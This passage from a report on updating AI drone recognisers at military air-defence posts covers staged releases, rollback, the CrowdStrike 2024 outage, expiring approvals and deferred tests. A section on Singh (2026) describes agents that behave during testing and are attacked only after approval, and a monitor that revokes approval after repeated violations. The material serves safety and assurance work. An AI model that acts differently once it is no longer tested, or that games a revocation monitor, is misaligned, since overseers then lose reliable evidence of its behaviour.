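Suppose each post has five engagements a night, and each post still on the old model lets through three extra attacks a day. The first three posts would need 20 nights to reach 300 engagements, and in that time the other 17 would let through 1,020 extra attacks. If the force instead widens the release to ten posts after seven nights, it reaches 305 engagements on night 11, and the extra attacks fall to 477. But seven more posts then start using the model after only 105 engagements, when a defect that appears in 1% of engagements would still have a 35%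 chance of being undiscovered.

### Choosing the first units

Microsoft suggests that organisations update lower-value devices first. A force that did this would start with its least important posts, but quiet posts have few engagements and may never meet the drone that the new model misses. If small quadcopters fly only near towns, even 3,000 engagements in open country won't reveal a weakness against them. Microsoft security executive David Weston told CRN that releasing in groups guards against "false assumptions" about location and hardware. This works only if the first group is varied, so the first three posts should differ in terrain, equipment and the drones they face.

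Tests on an unrepresentative sample can miss problems, as the US Air Force found in January 2010. New software in the ground control system for GPS satellites caused problems for between 8,000 and 10,000 of the military's more than 800,000 receivers, according to CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS*. SpaceNews reported that at least 86 weapons systems used the affected type of receiver. The Air Force's testers had no samples of that type, and the manufacturer's tests had found no problem, according to Associated Press' *Air Force* (2010).

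About 1% of receivers were affected, so a random sample of 100 would have had roughly a 63% chance of including one. Testing at least one receiver of every type would have been a better use of the same effort. The Air Force took less than two weeks to find the cause and begin a temporary fix. It couldn't easily have released the update to a few receivers first, because all of them depended on the same ground system. A force that runs its recogniser on one central server has the same difficulty, unless it can send data from different posts to different versions.

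### When the old version is no longer safe

Suppose the old model misses 50% of drones with the new airframe, the retrained model misses 50% of quadcopters, and each misses 5% of everything else. Each model's overall miss rate is then 5% plus 45% times the share of attacks that use the type of drone it is weak against. If the new airframe makes up 60% of attacks and quadcopters 10%, the old model misses 32% and the retrained model 9.5%. Going back to the old model would more than triple the misses, even though the retrained model has a serious defect. It would reduce them only if quadcopters became more common than the new airframe.

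The opponent has also already built drones that beat the old model, so it can exploit a return to that model on the first night. An older version is safe only in that the force knows its weaknesses.

But some defects endanger friendly aircraft. If the old model reliably recognises helicopters and the new one doesn't, the guns should go back to the old model immediately, whatever happens to the miss rate. The new model can still sound the alarm. To reduce missed drones, the post could combine the two models' alarms, as with the second detector. In this example, that keeps misses at or below 5% for every type.

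Crews should practise going back to the old version before they need to. They have to know how to load it without a network connection and which weaknesses come back with it. Engineers should also check that the old version still works with the current sensor software, which may have changed since they retired that version.

### Running two versions at once

During a staged release, some posts run the old model and some run the new one. If each version runs at ten posts and the opponent sends only quadcopters, the force misses 27.5% of them on average, instead of the 50% it would miss if every post ran the new model. Mixing versions therefore gives a force some protection against a single discovered weakness. That protection disappears if the opponent works out which posts run which version, because it can then send each post the type of drone its model is more likely to miss.

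Mixed versions also make daily work harder. A gunner who moves to another post may watch for the other version's mistakes, and systems at neighbouring posts may label the same object differently. Engineers have to maintain both versions, and each version collects engagements at only half the rate.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has rules for aircraft fleets that are only partly modified. Under the MAA's *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System*, a consultation draft from July 2025, the document that permits an aircraft type to fly states separate limits for aircraft with and without a modification. Officials stop listing the limits separately once every aircraft is at the same standard. The posts could likewise list each version's limits on a one-page notice displayed where the crew works.

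### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a civilian security company whose Falcon software looks for signs of intrusion on customers' computers. The program installed on each computer is called a sensor, and CrowdStrike sends it updates through two channels. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor software went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Threat data, which tells the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, went through a faster channel without those stages.

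| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse the way Windows programs communicate |
| 5 March | The template passes a stress test, and the first threat data using it goes out |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more sets of threat data go out and work as expected |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Two more sets go out, and computers begin to crash |
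| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike reverses the update |
| 29 July | About 99% as many Windows sensors are online as before the update |

The fault had been there since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four sets of threat data all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never needed to read that input. One of the July sets specified a value to match, so the sensor tried to read a 21st input, reached past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed. Because it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed with it.

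CrowdStrike's program for checking threat data before release also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. The company relied on that check, the March stress test and earlier successful releases, and did not test the new data in the part of the sensor that would read it.

Its analysis lists six findings. Nothing checked the number of inputs when engineers built the sensor, and nothing stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The 12 automated test cases for the template were too narrow, and the checking program had a logic error. Each new set of data needed its own test inside the sensor, and updates needed to be released in stages. Fixing any one of the first five problems would probably have prevented the crash, and a staged release would have limited the number of computers it reached.

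CrowdStrike reversed the update after 78 minutes, but TechTarget reported that many computers were already crashing each time they restarted, so the reversal didn't fix them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The affected devices included computers at hospitals and airlines. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand.

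CrowdStrike now sends threat data to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups, and waits for results at each stage. Customers can choose where and when to install the data. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security companies in its partner programme must also release updates gradually, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. Microsoft has added a way to send repairs to computers that can't start.

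### Which lessons apply to military updates

Military threat data files can travel through the same kind of fast channel. CrowdStrike's failure is a good reason to put such files through at least one live stage, even when they fall inside a change envelope. The computers crashed soon after receiving the data, so a trial on a few of them would probably have exposed the fault within about an hour.

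The four earlier releases are also a reason for a force to be careful about counting past successes. None of them used the 21st input, so they provided no evidence about it. The checking program relied on a mistaken assumption about the inputs, and testers can rely on one too if they take their list of drone types from the developers.

A post must be able to restore the old model when the updated system fails. It should keep a verified copy on site, because it can't count on downloading one over the network through the computer that has just failed.

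A faulty recogniser is harder to catch than a crash. It may keep running normally while it labels some drones as birds, and an error that occurs in 1% of engagements can take weeks to appear. CrowdStrike could also collect reports from a vast number of connected machines, but the force in the example has only 20 posts, and some may lose contact for days. An opponent who watches the first posts can start working on a countermeasure before the other posts have the update.

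Refusing updates isn't a safe alternative in either setting. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* notes that customers can pause threat-data updates but that the sensor then becomes less effective over time.

### Approvals that expire

A *conditional approval* is permission to use a system for a limited time, place or purpose, and it lapses or can be withdrawn. With an end date, the people who want to keep using the system have to make their case again, rather than leaving somebody else to gather evidence and argue for stopping.

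The MAA's draft provides two such approvals for aircraft. A Clearance with Limited Evidence is for an aircraft that officials believe meets its safety target, although its safety assessment is incomplete. An Operational Emergency Clearance is for use that is likely to put lives at greater risk than the target allows. It covers a specific activity for a set period, and officials may use it only for enemy threats, other life-threatening emergencies, related training or contingency planning. Both need a review at least every 12 months, and a Clearance with Limited Evidence can last at most five years. The regulator published a new issue of the rule, *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014), in November 2025, so a British team should check these limits against it.

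Update teams elsewhere could borrow this distinction. Nobody has tested the retrained model on old drones in fog. It may perform fine there, and testing could settle the question. The team already knows that the model has dangerous trouble with helicopters at dusk. More testing would only measure that danger better, so the team needs to restrict the guns or repair the model.

A yearly review is too slow against an opponent who changes every 90 days. The 30-day approval in the post's acceptance record could also end as soon as the opponent changes its drones. When the approval ends, the model should switch to a safer mode, such as alarm only, because turning it off at midnight during a raid could be worse than leaving it on.

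Temporary approvals can become permanent through repeated renewal. Civil aviation limits this risk for broken equipment by giving operators a fixed time to repair each item. According to the UK CAA's *Minimum Equipment List compliance*, operators can apply to use a procedure that extends most of these intervals once. A similar rule would let the post renew its approval if bad weather cancelled the test flights, but only once.

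Under US Army rules from 2002, an interim release of equipment came with a "get-well plan" of conditions to resolve and a signed statement of the equipment's shortcomings for the receiving command. The Army signed a new policy this summer, described in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026). Programmes now choose only the requirements relevant to their equipment and agree beforehand with safety, test and supply specialists on the evidence they will need. The portfolio acquisition executive approves the release.

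The Army tried this for six months with 26 programmes, which reported less paperwork and faster decisions. One drone programme delivered its equipment more than eight months sooner. McCallum, who leads this work for the Army, gives no figures for defects found after release, so the pilot is better evidence of speed than of safety. Agreeing on the evidence early would still help the post, as long as it also covers tests the team postpones.

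### Approvals that monitoring can revoke

An end date doesn't help if the model starts failing on the second day. A revocable approval ends early if monitoring finds too many failures. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 already tells testers to support monitoring tools, such as automated systems that alert the crew or disengage "if problematic performance occurs".

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) tested revocable monitoring on civilian software agents in a simulated environment. The attacker left an agent alone during testing and interfered only after approval. No test that ends at approval can detect this, however strict it is. The expected number of extra violations grows with every task that nobody inspects afterwards.

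The monitor keeps a score that compares the accepted violation rate with higher ones. Suppose the accepted rate is 5% and the alternative is 50%. The score starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 10, because a violation is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each clean task multiplies it by about 0.53. If the monitor revokes approval when the score reaches 20, the chance that it ever revokes approval for an agent whose true rate is at or below 5% is at most one in 20. A violation, a clean task and another violation bring the score to about 53, so the monitor revokes approval after three tasks.

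A monitor that tests only one alternative can miss a smaller problem. If violations occur in 15% of tasks, three times the accepted rate, clean tasks pull this score down faster than violations push it up. Singh's preferred monitor therefore averages the scores for many possible rates. The results for 48 deployments of 24 tasks each were:

| Average per deployment | No revocation | With revocation |
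|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12.00 | 3.81 |
| Tasks done | 24.00 | 12.21 |

The monitor revoked approval in 45 of the 48 deployments. A version with a single alternative allowed 4.71 violations. Neither version raised a false alarm in 48 deployments without an attack, though that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

Violations fell partly because stopping early meant doing less work. But at the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would still have produced about 6.1 violations, more than the actual 3.81. Revocation prevented about eight violations and left about 12 tasks undone, so it was worthwhile if a violation did more harm than leaving roughly 1.4 tasks undone.

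At the air-defence post, an undone task could mean a night without a recogniser. An opponent who learned the revocation rule could get the model switched off by sending drones it knows the model misses. Revocation should therefore put the post into a safer mode with extra observers, much like an expired approval. Singh's guarantee also requires reliable records of every outcome, but the post may not learn of a missed drone until someone finds the wreckage. The monitor acts only after violations, so it can't replace a ban on firing near helicopters, and Singh did not test physical harm.

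### Finishing the skipped tests

The acceptance record lists the 14 days of tests that the team skipped. To make sure that someone runs them, each needs an owner, a date and a consequence for missing it. For the post, the list might look like this, with dates counted from the new drone's first flight:

| Skipped test | Days of work | Owner | Due | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security scan of the new libraries | 1 | Security officer | Day 20 | The post disconnects the computer from the wider network |
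| Helicopters at dusk | 4 | Test director | Day 28 | The guns stay off whenever any helicopter might be near |
| Other friendly aircraft | 2 | Air liaison officer | Day 34 | The guns fire only at drones that the crew has identified by eye |
| Old drones in rain and fog | 4 | Range manager | Day 40 | The post adds observers in bad weather |
| A large raid with the full crew | 3 | Training officer | Day 45 | The approval covers only the alarm |

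Owners need control over the aircraft, people or range time that their test requires. If they can't get it, they should say so before the due date. A test comes off the list when the model passes it, or when the official who accepted the risk agrees in writing that it no longer matters. If the model fails, the team applies the staged release's criteria for pausing or returning.

When another expedited update arrives, testers should run the outstanding tests on the newest version, since results for a retired model are of limited use. The original due dates should still apply. If each update reset the due dates, a force could postpone the fog test for years while appearing to be only a few weeks behind.

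Each expedited update creates 21 days of work for the testers, seven before release and 14 afterwards. One test team can manage this if the opponent changes every 90 days. If the opponent changes every 21 days, a single failed test puts the team behind. At 15 days, the next version arrives before the team can finish testing the current one, so the team never finishes testing any version.

The split arrangement for accepting risk already sends a third expedited update in a row to a higher official, to limit the accumulated assurance loss. The same rule could also require the team, before releasing that update, to complete any test that both earlier updates had skipped. If the only such test were the four-day fog test, the response time would rise from 16 days to 20, and exposure to a 90-day opponent from 18% to 22%.

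If waiting four more days would lead to too many deaths, the higher official could allow one exception. The official would then have to provide the testers, aircraft or range time needed to finish the list, and set a date after which the approval would cover only the alarm. The count of unfinished updates would return to zero only when the version in service had passed every test on the list.
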